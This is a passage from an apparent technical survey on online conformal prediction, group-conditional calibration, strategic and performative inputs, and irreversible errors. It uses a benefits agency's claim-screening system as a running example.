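MVP needs the misfit scores to be spread out. If every claim had the same score, any cut-off would cover either all of them or none. The operator can prevent this by adding a tiny random amount to each score.

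For a group with $n$ claims in one range of cut-offs, the proven coverage gap shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, which is the best possible rate. But the multiplier is so large that, with 20 groups and 20 ranges, the bound exceeds 100% unless $n$ is more than 10,000. Bastani and colleagues suspect their proof overstates the gap, and MVP did much better than the bound in their tests. In one test, they predicted share-price volatility for 20 overlapping groups: every trading day, every second day, every third day and so on. After they disturbed the returns by different amounts in different groups, MVP still met its target in each group and ACI did not.

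In another test, they sorted the days by misfit score, so each was harder than the last. ACI kept its average coverage on target by outputting the widest possible interval on most days, while MVP's cut-offs rose with the scores.

An operator who doesn't need the condition on cut-offs can ask only for *group-conditional coverage*, and a simple extension of ACI provides it. As *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* describes, each group $j$ gets its own number $\theta_j$, which starts at zero. The cut-off for a claim is the sum of the numbers for its groups. After a miss, each of those numbers rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)$, and after a hit each falls by $\eta\alpha$, where $\eta$ is the step size. After the group's first $T_j$ claims, its coverage gap is therefore exactly

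$$\frac{|\theta_j|}{\eta\,T_j}.$$

In ordinary ACI, the level can't go far outside its range, which completes the proof. With groups, the same argument limits only the sum of the groups' numbers, so one could become very large while another becomes very negative. The paper proves that no number grows faster than $\sqrt T$, which gives a coverage gap of order $\sqrt T/T_j$, a weak bound for small groups.

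Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, get a bound that depends mostly on the group's own size. Their method, POGO, extends the universal portfolio method to groups and, like that method, has no step size to choose. It keeps one imaginary account for each group and, for each claim, adds up the half-widths from the accounts of the groups the claim belongs to.

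The table gives limits on the coverage gap, in percentage points, after 10,000 claims with 20 groups, a 5% target and misfit scores between 0 and 1. The ACI figures leave out constants, while the POGO figures include them.

| Claims in the group | ACI for groups, step 0.05 | POGO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No useful limit | 30 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 15 | 2.2 |

Bharti and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 groups, a few of which were rare and had drifting scores. The universal portfolio method without groups covered at most 70% of cases in the worst group, although the targets were 90% or higher. With bounded scores, POGO stayed within three points of the target in every group. POGO also predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, using hospital records with groups based on race, sex and insurance. Its intervals were slightly shorter than those of the group version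 of ACI, but its coverage was one or two points too low.

### Why low regret is not enough

ACI is a form of online gradient descent on the pinball loss. After each case, it takes a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Gradient descent has a standard regret bound, but ACI's coverage guarantee doesn't follow from it, because a cut-off just below the score has almost no loss but still counts as a full miss.

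A fixed step size also shows that the regret and coverage guarantees are separate. The standard regret bound then grows in proportion to $T$, so it doesn't show that regret per claim shrinks. The coverage gap still shrinks like $1/T$, and the proof doesn't use the loss.

Low regret is less of a guarantee of coverage when groups are involved. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and the cut-off ignores the current case, low regret implies the right coverage. But in a method for groups, the cut-off has to depend on the case. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* shows that low regret within every group then guarantees nothing about coverage, even with independent draws from one distribution. For example, if the file revealed the misfit score of the right answer, a method could set each cut-off just below that score. The loss would be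 close to zero in every group, but every set would exclude the right answer.

The equivalence between low swap regret and correct coverage at each cut-off extends to groups. Under the same smoothness assumption, low swap regret within every group gives multivalid coverage.

### What groups cost

Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, provided the method behind the best general upper bound on multicalibration error, which is of order $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\ln|G|}$, up to further logarithmic factors. The bound therefore grows slowly with the number of groups. Going from 20 groups to 2,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln|G|}$ from 1.7 to 2.8.

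In ordinary calibration, error can grow slightly more slowly than $T^{2/3}$, with Dai and Fishelson's exponent of 0.66294. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proved that this improvement is impossible for multicalibration. If groups may depend on the forecast, three non-overlapping groups are enough to force an error of order $T^{2/3}$ on any forecaster.

In the proof, an oblivious adversary puts the true chance of an error in each file. The chances cycle through about $T^{1/3}$ evenly spaced values between 25% and 75%. For 10,000 claims, that could be 11 values, each occurring about 900 times. Three groups then sort the claims by comparing the forecast with the true chance, using a margin that is a small fraction of the spacing between values:

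- In the overshoot group, the forecast is too high by at least the margin.
- In the undershoot group, it is too low by at least the margin.
- In the honest group, it is within the margin.

Forecasters who beat $T^{2/3}$ at ordinary calibration make the gaps between forecasts and true chances cancel, for example by announcing 10% for a claim whose true chance is 7%. Here, that claim would fall into the overshoot group, where every forecast is too high, so the gaps add up. Each overshoot or undershoot adds at least the margin, which is of order $T^{-1/3}$, to the expected error. If a fixed share of the $T$ forecasts overshoot or undershoot, the expected error is therefore at least of order $T^{2/3}$.

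If the forecaster is mostly honest, it can't avoid the noise in the outcomes. In the honest group, claims with different true chances never share a forecast value, so their noise can't cancel. There are about $T^{1/3}$ true chances with about $T^{2/3}$ claims each. The noise for each true chance is of order $\sqrt{T^{2/3}}=T^{1/3}$, so the total is of order $T^{2/3}$. The forecaster can choose when to be honest, but only before it sees the outcome. As long as it is honest on a fixed share of claims, this freedom reduces the noise by at most a constant factor.

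Groups that depend only on the case can't detect an overshoot directly. The paper instead uses about $\log^3 T$ groups, which is about 780 for 10,000 claims, ignoring constants. The groups are based on Walsh functions, which are patterns of plus and minus signs across the possible true chances. A forecaster with a small error in all of these groups must be close to honest on average. The lower bound is again $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

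A small fixed number of case-only groups doesn't worsen the rate. The agency can tell from the file which groups a claim belongs to before the system makes its forecast, so it can run a separate ordinary forecaster for each combination of groups. There are at most $2^{|G|}$ combinations, so the total error grows by at most that factor, however many claims arrive. The actual increase is smaller because each forecaster handles fewer claims. If each forecaster's error grows like the two-thirds power of its own number of claims, the factor is about $2^{|G|/3}$. At 10,000 claims, three groups would double the error from 464 to 928. Ten groups would raise it to about 4,700, while the general upper bound is about 700 if its further logarithms are ignored. This method doesn't work for groups that depend on the forecast, because the agency wouldn't know which forecaster to use until it had made the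 forecast.

### Rare groups and groups nobody listed

Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims come from seasonal workers. The total error allowance, of order 464, is too large to limit this group's error, which would be only 100 even if the forecast chance of error were 0% for every claim in the group and the system got them all wrong. For the allowance to limit a group's average gap to five percentage points, the group would have to contain 9,280 of the 10,000 claims. If a group always makes up 1% of claims, the agency would have to process eight billion claims to reach the same limit, ignoring constants and logarithms.

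A separate forecaster for seasonal workers would reach an error of five points per claim sooner. Its total error after $n$ of their claims is of order $n^{2/3}$, which is five points per claim when $n$ is 8,000. At 100 claims a month, that takes nearly seven years. Noarov and colleagues give a more general bound for any event that depends on the case and the forecast. The average gap within the event is of order $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of cases in it. This is ten points for 100 cases, but the bound also includes a logarithmic factor of about 15 here, which makes it too large to be useful.

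The agency can get a useful guarantee for a rare group by settling for one weaker than calibration. With one known cut-off, a separate rule for the 100 seasonal workers' claims can keep expected swap regret within $\tfrac12\sqrt{2\times100}$, which is about 7 wrong decisions, or $3,500. Letting the system decide all 100 claims at a 40% error rate would cost $14,000 more than escalating them, so this bound rules out the failure described at the start of the section. For overlapping groups, the method of Noarov and colleagues can track just two events per group: the claims the system decides and the claims it escalates. This again adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

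No method can remove the effect of chance in small groups. A system with a true error rate of 5% makes between 1 and 9 errors in 100 decisions about 97% of the time, so the agency can't tell from 100 audited decisions whether the true rate is 5% or 8%.

The agency also has to name its groups in advance. Guarantees for age groups and regions don't cover seasonal workers if the agency didn't list them as a group or the file doesn't identify them. Adding every group that might matter takes more computation, since the running time of Gupta and colleagues' algorithms grows in proportion to the number of groups. An adversary can also look for a weak group that the agency left out.

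### A test with language models

Salem and colleagues also tested group-conditional risk control on their three small language models. Their method assumes exchangeable data, so its guarantee isn't an online one. It arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then levels of difficulty. It uses past questions to set a threshold for each group, at a stricter confidence level that accounts for the number of groups. The method first checks a new question against the threshold of its most specific group. If the question fails, the method checks it against the threshold of the next broader group, which it sets using only the past questions that the narrower groups left unanswered.

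The table compares this method with a single threshold on school science questions, at a target selective risk of 10%. Each trial is one random split of the questions into past and new ones.

| Model | Trials above target, single threshold | Trials above target, group thresholds | Acting rate, single threshold | Acting rate, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 11% | 0% | 85% | 48% |
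| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 0% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 3% | 29% | 8% |

The group thresholds kept errors down, but the systems acted on far fewer questions. About 11 of the 37 points Qwen lost came from the stricter confidence level. Most of the rest came from setting the broader groups' thresholds on the harder questions left over. On a more difficult test, Qwen abstained on everything, and Llama exceeded the target in its worst group by 1.4 points.

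The difficulty levels came from the model's own confidence score, which the thresholds also use. To check that this overlap hadn't produced the result, Salem and colleagues redefined difficulty using another model's score and then made hard questions more common. A single threshold exceeded the target in 31–39% of trials, while separate thresholds for each level did so in 2–7%.

The exchangeability assumption matters in practice. When Salem and colleagues changed Qwen's prompt so that it reasoned before answering, a threshold set under the old prompt gave a 20% error rate, twice the target. Recalibrating the threshold on questions answered under the new prompt lowered the error rate to 7%, but the acting rate fell from 67% to 36%.

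Salem and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 30 past questions, because even a perfect record on so few can't establish a low error rate. With the agency's 5% target, 20 groups and the same correction, certifying a group takes at least 117 audited decisions, even if the system gets every one right. The agency therefore couldn't certify a threshold for seasonal workers from 100 past claims. Until it had audited more, it would have to escalate all their claims or use a broader group's threshold.

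## Inputs that change in response to the rule

Claimants and their advisers want particular decisions, so they may change what they submit once they learn how the benefits agency's system works. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) partly allows for this, because its long-run miss rate reaches the target even against an adaptive adversary.

The adversary can still choose when the misses happen, within the limit on bursts derived earlier, and whose claims they affect. Suppose the target allows 500 misses in 10,000 claims and a fraud ring causes 400 of them. ACI then widens its sets until everyone else's claims produce only about 100, so honest claimants wait for a reviewer more often. ACI also counts every miss equally. If each of the ring's claims costs the agency $5,000 instead of the usual $500, those 400 misses cost $2 million instead of $200,000, at the same miss rate. (The next section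 covers a model in which abstaining on planted claims costs nothing.)

### Why regret loses its meaning

Regret compares thresholds on the claims that arrived, although people might have submitted different claims under another threshold. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the player makes different choices but the adversary still reacts to the original ones. A method can have low regret despite high losses if its threshold leads people to submit claims on which every threshold fails.

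Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, give an example with two classification rules and people who can alter their inputs slightly:

| Rule in use | Its error rate | Error rate of the other rule on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 25% | 90% |

Rule A is better, but judging by the records collected while it is in use, B would make far fewer errors. A method that minimises regret therefore switches to B, and the error rate rises to 25%. Judging by the new records, A would get 90% wrong, so the method stays with B. Its regret is zero, but over 10,000 claims it makes 500 more errors than it would have made with A.

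*Policy regret* corrects the comparison by using the loss the best fixed choice would have had if the other side had reacted to that choice. Chen and colleagues use a version called Stackelberg regret. They prove that, in their example, no method can have both low ordinary regret and low Stackelberg regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that ordinary and policy regret can conflict in the same way in repeated games.

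No method can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary who watches the first choice. If the player starts with a particular threshold, every later decision is wrong, whichever threshold the player uses. Ordinary regret is therefore zero, even though a different first choice would have avoided all the losses.

The problem becomes solvable if the adversary reacts only to the last $m$ choices, an assumption that *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also makes. Arora and colleagues keep each threshold for a block of $\tau$ cases, with $\tau$ larger than $m$, and treat the block's average loss as one observation. Earlier thresholds can then affect only the first $m$ cases of a block. If the original method has regret $R(T)$, policy regret is at most

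$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

For a standard bandit method, the regret bound grows like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ claims. With ten thresholds and advisers who react to the last 100 choices, the best block length for a million claims is about 630, but the bound is still 0.48 per claim, where 1 is the largest possible loss.

In Chen and colleagues' setting, an operator who knows how far people can alter an input can work out how well many of the unused rules would have performed. A rule whose boundary lies far from the submitted input would have classified it the same way under any permitted alteration. Their algorithm, Grinder, uses this to reduce Stackelberg regret to roughly order $\sqrt T$, although the bound also depends on how finely the inputs divide up the possible rules.

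### When applicants alter their files

Escalation can discourage people from altering their files. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies applicants whose true scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, where a positive score means that the applicant qualifies. Suppose applicants are willing to raise their apparent scores by up to 0.4 to be accepted. If the system accepts everyone who appears to score at least 0, it wrongly accepts the 10% of applicants whose true scores are between −0.4 and 0.

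If the system instead escalates apparent scores between −0.4 and 0.4, no unqualified applicant can reach the acceptance level. The same 10% now go to reviewers. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and an escalation as a loss of 0.12, the average loss per applicant falls from 0.10 to 0.012. However, the 10% of applicants with true scores between 0 and 0.4 are qualified but must now alter their files to be accepted without review. The calculation also requires knowing how much applicants will raise their apparent scores.

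Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, extend the idea to prediction sets. Their method has three steps:

1. The operator lists the alterations that applicants might make, including none at all.
2. For each past case with a known answer, the operator applies every alteration on the list and keeps the worst misfit score for the right answer.
3. The operator sets the cut-off from these worst scores, in the same way as split conformal prediction.

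If the original cases are exchangeable, so are their worst scores. A new case's worst score therefore stays within the cut-off with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it does, the set contains the right answer whichever listed alteration the applicant chooses.

Suppose the misfit of an answer is 1 minus the probability the system gives it, and the agency's ordinary cut-off for 95% coverage is 0.70. The system then decides a claim when its confidence in one answer exceeds 70%. People whose claims should fail learn to word them so that the probability of refusal drops by 0.1. If 400 of 10,000 claims should fail and have a misfit for refusal between 0.60 and 0.70, rewording pushes them all past the cut-off. Misses rise from 500 (5%) to 900 (9%), and the system wrongly grants the 400 additional claims it misses.

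With Csillag and colleagues' method, the agency adds 0.1 to the misfit score of each past claim that should have failed, then recalculates the 95% point. The new cut-off can't exceed 0.80, because no score has risen by more than 0.1. If the new cut-off is 0.78, the system decides a claim only when its confidence exceeds 78%. Claims with confidence between 70% and 78% now go to reviewers, even when the claimant altered nothing.

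The guarantee requires that the right answer stay the same when people alter their files, so it covers someone who hides a job but not someone who leaves one to qualify. The past files must also show what people submit before they adapt. Finally, the alterations may depend on how the system scores files, but not on the cut-off. An operator can avoid this last condition by listing the response to every possible cut-off, but this makes the sets larger.

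The list of alterations may also be wrong. Csillag and colleagues prove that coverage falls by no more than the average distance between what people really do and the closest alteration on the list. They measure this distance in *total variation*, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Two fixed alterations that differ even slightly are at the maximum distance of 1, which makes the bound useless, so Csillag and colleagues recommend listing alterations with some randomness.

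In the experiments, a simulated applicant altered their input in whichever way benefited them most after subtracting the cost of the change. The target was 90% coverage. The experiments used two models, one trained in the ordinary way and one retrained repeatedly on altered inputs.

| Task | Model | Coverage, standard method | Coverage, strategic method | Extra answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
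| Student dropout | Ordinary | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Student dropout | Retrained | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Spam email | Ordinary | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Spam email | Retrained | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |

A spam filter has only two answers. If the standard sets mostly held one answer, an average increase of 1.06 means nearly every set held both, and nearly every message would need a reviewer. The retrained model needed a much smaller increase, so the agency should improve the model before it widens the sets.

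These results come from alterations that the method was set up to handle. In simulations by Csillag and colleagues, coverage held when students put in less effort than expected, but generally fell below the target when they put in more, unless the operator had already planned for a great deal of effort. ACI doesn't need a list of possible alterations. It would respond to the extra misses, but only after they had happened and if the agency learned about them. The strategic method needs no feedback and protects the agency starting with the first claim.

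### When the whole population shifts

A rule can also change who applies and what happens to them. For example, a loan may help a borrower repay other debts or push them into default, so a bank's lending rule affects the defaults that the bank later uses to retrain the rule. Researchers call predictions *performative* when using them changes the people or outcomes being predicted. Retraining may reach an equilibrium, where retraining on the data that a rule produces gives the same rule.

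Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when prediction sets can have the right coverage at that point. They describe the strength of the reaction with a constant $L$. If $D(f)$ is the distribution of cases under rule $f$, then for any two rules,

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(D(f),D(g)\bigr)\le L\,d(f,g),$$

where TV is total variation and $d$ is the distance between the rules.

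Suppose the agency forecasts the share of claims that are fraudulent. When the forecast is higher, the agency delays more claims and more honest people give up applying, so the actual share rises. If the actual share is 6% plus half the forecast, then $L=0.5$. A first forecast of 6% produces an actual share of 9%. Retraining raises the forecast to 9%, which raises the share to 10.5%, and this continues until both settle at 12%. In general, if the actual share is $a$ plus $L$ times the forecast, both settle at $a/(1-L)$.

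The feedback also magnifies errors in the estimated starting share. If the starting share were 7%, the equilibrium would be 14%, so an error of one point becomes an error of two. With $L=0.9$, it would become an error of ten points. To offset this, the agency has to estimate the starting share $1/(1-L)$ times as precisely, which takes about $1/(1-L)^2$ times as much data, or 4 times as much at $L=0.5$ and 100 times as much at $L=0.9$. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method with informative sets can avoid this growth.

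When $L$ is 1 or more, extra data can't solve the problem. Suppose all files look alike, and the share of fraud is always either 0.1 points above the forecast or 0.1 points below it. In the first case, retraining drives the share up to 99.9%, and in the second, it drives the share down to 0.1%. At equilibrium, the only valid one-answer set is "fraudulent" in the first case and "honest" in the second. But at any given forecast the two populations differ by at most 0.2 points, and for any sample size there is a gap too small to detect. The agency therefore can't tell which answer it may safely leave out, and has to include both. (If coverage only had to hold on average over many repetitions, it could leave out an answer at random 5% of the time, but such sets would be useless.)

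This doesn't contradict ACI's guarantee, which concerns an average over time and allows sets that include every possible answer. Mahrous and Di Pietro also cite a 2025 result by Juan Perdomo that forecasts can be multicalibrated however strong the feedback is. Unlike an informative set, calibrated probabilities don't have to rule out any answer.

Whether $L$ is below the limit of 1 can depend on the units used to measure the distance between rules. In the fraud example, the forecast and the outcome are both shares of claims, so $L$ is the fraction of each change in the forecast that reappears in the data. Mahrous and Di Pietro also give a lending example in which a bank approves everyone above a cutoff credit score. If a loan changes the chance of default by $\lambda$ and the density of scores is at most $B$, then $L=\lambda B$. With $\lambda=0.2$ and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, $L$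 is 0.2. If the same scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 100, $L$ falls to 0.002, although borrowers behave the same way. An operator who estimates $L$ from a pilot should therefore check how strongly retraining responds to its own effects before comparing $L$ with 1.

When $L$ is below 1, the agency can reach useful sets in two stages. It first deploys and retrains the model repeatedly until the forecasts settle. It then holds the model fixed, collects fresh cases under it and applies split conformal prediction. If the final rule is within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium, coverage at equilibrium is at least $1-\alpha-L\varepsilon$. In the fraud example, a forecast two points from equilibrium lowers coverage by at most one point.

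In Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations, the number of cases needed to bring the excess miss rate below two points was about $107/(1-L)^2+97$. This gives 204 cases without feedback and 525 at $L=0.5$, which is about 2.6 times as many rather than 4 times, because the constant 97 does not grow with $L$. They also simulated strategic borrowers using real credit data. Sets based on historical cases fell well below their 90% target as manipulation grew stronger. The retrained method stayed close to the target, but its intervals were wider.

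These guarantees apply only once the population has settled, and a determined adversary may never let it settle. They also leave the retraining period uncovered. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, protect each step along the way. The operator starts with a threshold that escalates everything and lowers it gradually. Before each step from $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ to $\lambda$, the operator checks that

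$$\text{error rate at }\lambda\text{ on current cases}+\text{sampling margin}+\tau(\lambda_{\text{old}}-\lambda)\le\alpha.$$

The last term allows for the population's reaction. Suppose the agency wants to lower its threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. On this month's claims, the lower threshold would have led to wrong decisions on 3.2% of claims received, with a sampling margin of 0.6 points. With $\tau=0.1$, the allowance for the reaction to a change of 0.10 is 1 point. The total of 4.8% is below the 5% target, so the step is safe. With high probability, the error rate stays within the target at every step, provided that $\tau$ exceeds the population's true sensitivity. The operator usually doesn't know that sensitivity and has to judge it from experience. Like the equilibrium results, the method assumes that people react only to the current threshold, not to earlier ones.

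### When the forecaster has its own aims

The forecaster may also have a financial interest in how its forecasts are used. Suppose a supplier forecasts the chance of error for each claim and earns a fee for every claim the system decides. Half of 10,000 claims have a 2% risk of error and half have a 30% risk. The agency escalates claims with a forecast above 20%. With honest forecasts, it would escalate the 5,000 riskier claims, and the system would make 100 errors on the rest. If the supplier instead forecasts 16% for every claim, the agency escalates nothing and the system makes 1,600 errors. The forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, because the system gets 16% of the claims wrong.

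Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out exactly how much freedom a calibration test leaves a forecaster. They assume that the statistical behaviour of the cases stays the same over time and that the penalty for failing the test is large enough to deter the forecaster. In the long run, a forecaster who knows the true risks can pass by merging cases in any way and reporting the average risk of each merged group. Statisticians call such forecasts a mean-preserving contraction of the true risks. The forecaster can hide differences between cases but can't exaggerate them. The most it can gain equals the value of Bayesian persuasion, a standard problem in economics in which a sender commits in advance to a way of disclosing information.

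The supplier can merge only some of the claims. With a cut-off of 12%, a forecast of 16% for every claim would send them all to reviewers. The supplier earns more by merging the low-risk claims with just enough high-risk ones to bring their average risk to 12%. The table shows the most profitable calibrated forecasts at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Forecasts | Claims decided | Errors | Error rate among decisions |
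|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Honest: 2% and 30% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 5% | 5% and 30% | 5,600 | 280 | 5% |
| 12% | 12% and 30% | 7,778 | 933 | 12% |
| 20% | 16% for all | 10,000 | 1,600 | 16% |

A self-interested supplier can't hide the average error rate. Calibration still keeps the error rate among decided claims at or below the cut-off, so an agency with a 5% cut-off keeps its promise. But the agency can't tell from the forecasts that honest ones would have lowered the error rate to 2%.

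Calibration within groups can expose some of this. If the high-risk claims all come from self-employed people and the agency tracks that group, it will see error rates of 2% and 30% among claims that all received a forecast of 16%. The supplier can still merge claims that differ only in ways the agency can't observe. A coarse forecast also doesn't prove bad faith, since a forecaster who knows nothing about the claims can pass the test with uninformative forecasts.

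A supplier may also prefer vague forecasts even when it doesn't care which decision is made. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, a financial platform knows whether the chance of a rising market is 5% or 95%. Its users spend more time on the platform when they are unsure, but precise forecasts improve its reputation. Among calibrated forecasts, 15% and 85% benefit the platform most.

Real tests have to tolerate some calibration error, which gives the forecaster more freedom in choosing what to report. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies which forecasts best serve a self-interested party within such an allowance. When that party's payoff doesn't depend on the outcome, these forecasts are miscalibrated at the extremes and perfectly calibrated in the middle. At the agency, with the 12% cut-off and an allowance of one percentage point per claim, the supplier could get 8,333 claims decided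 instead of 7,778, and the error rate among those 8,333 would be 13.2%.

Replacing the test with simple learning can leave the agency worse off. Jain and Perchet consider a decision-maker who, after each forecast, takes the action with the best total record for that forecast, as many standard low-regret methods do. The forecaster can always do at least as well against this decision-maker as against a calibration test, and sometimes better. In their example, the forecaster reports honestly for the first half of the game and then swaps the meanings of its two forecasts. The decision-maker keeps acting on the old record for a while, which raises the forecaster's average payoff from 2 to about 2.5. A calibration test would detect the swap, because the frequency of the outcome after a 20% forecast would drift towards 50%.

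### Playing against a calibrated opponent

Calibration gives a decision-maker some protection against an opponent who plans ahead. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies a repeated game in which a leader chooses a strategy each round. The follower can't see the strategy, so it makes a calibrated forecast of it and chooses its own best response to that forecast. Let $V^*$ be what the leader would earn if it announced its best strategy and the follower responded to it. In the long run, the leader can earn $V^*$ on average, but no more.

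Suppose a fraud ring decides what share of its claims to make fraudulent, and the agency lets the system grant claims whenever the forecast share of fraud is at most 12%. If the ring had to announce its share, it would choose 12% and get 12 fraudulent claims granted out of every 100. It can't do better in the long run by behaving honestly for a while and then cheating. The agency's forecasts for granted claims are all at most 12%, and because they are calibrated, the actual share of fraud among those claims can't stay above 12%.

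The general proof also groups the rounds by the second party's response. Within each group, that response is best against the average forecast, and calibration makes the average forecast match the first party's average strategy. The first party therefore earns about as much as it would by announcing that average strategy, and that amount is at most $V^*$. The forecasts need to be right only on average within each group, as in the earlier rule for a single known cut-off.

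The protection is limited because $V^*$ can be a poor result for the agency. At 12% fraud, granting a claim costs the agency $60 on average, the same as escalating it, so the agency gains nothing from letting the system handle the ring's claims. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that the first party can learn to earn $V^*$ without initially knowing the other's payoffs. But their bound on the shortfall shrinks only like $T^{-1/14}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and $T^{-1/14}$ is still 0.37 after a million rounds.

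The agency must also be able to tell which claims come from the ring. Suppose 1,000 fraudulent claims arrive along with 9,000 honest ones, and the system errs on all the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones. That makes 1,180 errors in 10,000 claims. If nothing in the files distinguishes the two kinds, forecasting an 11.8% chance of error for every claim is calibrated and below the cut-off, so the system grants all 1,000 fraudulent claims.

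## Errors that cannot be undone

An average error rate of 0.1% over a million cases allows 1,000 errors. If the errors are overpayments, the benefits agency can recover the money. But suppose the agency also handles urgent claims from people who run medical equipment at home and can't pay their electricity bill. The system can pay such a claim at once or put it in the ordinary queue, and someone who waits too long may die. A long-run average guarantee does little to protect these claimants, because the method behind it corrects the threshold after an error has happened.

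The agency instead needs to limit the chance of making even one fatal error across all claims. To keep that chance below 1% over a million claims, the chance per claim has to average about one in 100 million. A system with a one-in-a-million chance per claim would have a 63% chance of causing at least one death over the same million claims.

### Multiplying chances instead of adding losses

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, account for irreversible errors in the objective. The payoff $\mu_t$ for case $t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that case, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe on all $T$ cases is then the product $\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_T$.

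The system never observes these payoffs, since an operator can see whether someone died but not how likely the death was. It learns only by escalating a case to a *mentor*, a reviewer with a fixed policy, who shows it what to do. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the system's. Most regret bounds let total regret grow as long as regret per case shrinks. Here, both total regret and the share of cases escalated must approach zero as $T$ grows. Longer deployments can be safer in total because the operator fixes $T$ in advance, and a system with a larger $T$ escalates more cases.

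The guarantee only limits how much worse the system does than the mentor, so it doesn't protect against the mentor's own errors. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error on each claim, a system with no regret still has a 63% chance of causing at least one death over a million claims.

### Why asking rarely can end in catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the share of cases on which a system asks for help shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that on some problems, the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. This is true even if the cases are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the system knows all of them in advance.

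In the proof, the adversary divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and most dangerous in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

For example, if a system faces a million cases across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions, it asks none in at least 9,000 of the sections. It has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 cases. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, but the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000.

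The number of sections matters because the danger of a wrong action can rise only gradually from the edge of a section. With a million sections, the danger would stay so low that even a system that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With fewer than 1,000, the system could ask a question in every section. The proof therefore uses many more sections than questions, but many fewer than cases.

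### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

The positive theorem covers problems where the mentor's policy belongs to a known and reasonably simple class of rules. The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard online learning method, with a check for unfamiliar cases:

1. It draws up a finite list of rules that approximates the whole class, and gives each rule a weight.
2. For each case, it usually draws a rule at random according to the weights and notes which action that rule recommends.
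3. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.
4. It looks for a similar past case on which the mentor chose the recommended action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks.
5. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

Hedge limits how often the system departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance check limits the harm from each departure. The total added risk is at most the number of departures times the largest harm from any one departure. When $n$ numbers describe each case, the bound on this total shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of cases on which the system asks the mentor shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table gives both for a million cases, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

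| Numbers describing each case | Share of cases escalated | Added chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 53% | 28% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

The logarithm alone would multiply the last column by about 14. Even without it, bringing the added chance down to 1% would take $10^{22}$ cases with five numbers per case. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't give the agency a usable figure for a realistic claim file.

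### What the theorem assumes

The first condition, *local generalisation*, says that the mentor's action for one case is nearly as safe for a similar case. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for case $x$, then for any other case $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $L$ is a constant that the system doesn't need to know. Suppose the mentor pays at once when a claimant's backup battery will last less than 48 hours. The condition then requires that someone with 47 hours left be almost as safe in the queue as with immediate payment. It fails if one small detail makes a large difference, such as a tick in the box for "ventilator". The distance between files must then treat a ticked and an unticked box as far apart.

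Without local generalisation, a single departure from the mentor's policy could guarantee catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that no system that rarely asks for help can then be safe, even if it meets the other conditions.

The second condition limits the class of rules in one of two ways. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when every right answer follows some rule in the class. Take rules of the form "pay at once if the battery will last less than $h$ hours". If the files record whole hours from 1 to 100, there are 101 rules and the Littlestone dimension is 6, because each mistake can rule out at least half of the rules that remain. If battery life can be any number, the dimension is infinite, because the adversary can keep submitting claims in the middle of the range where $h$ could still lie, and the system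 can be wrong every time.

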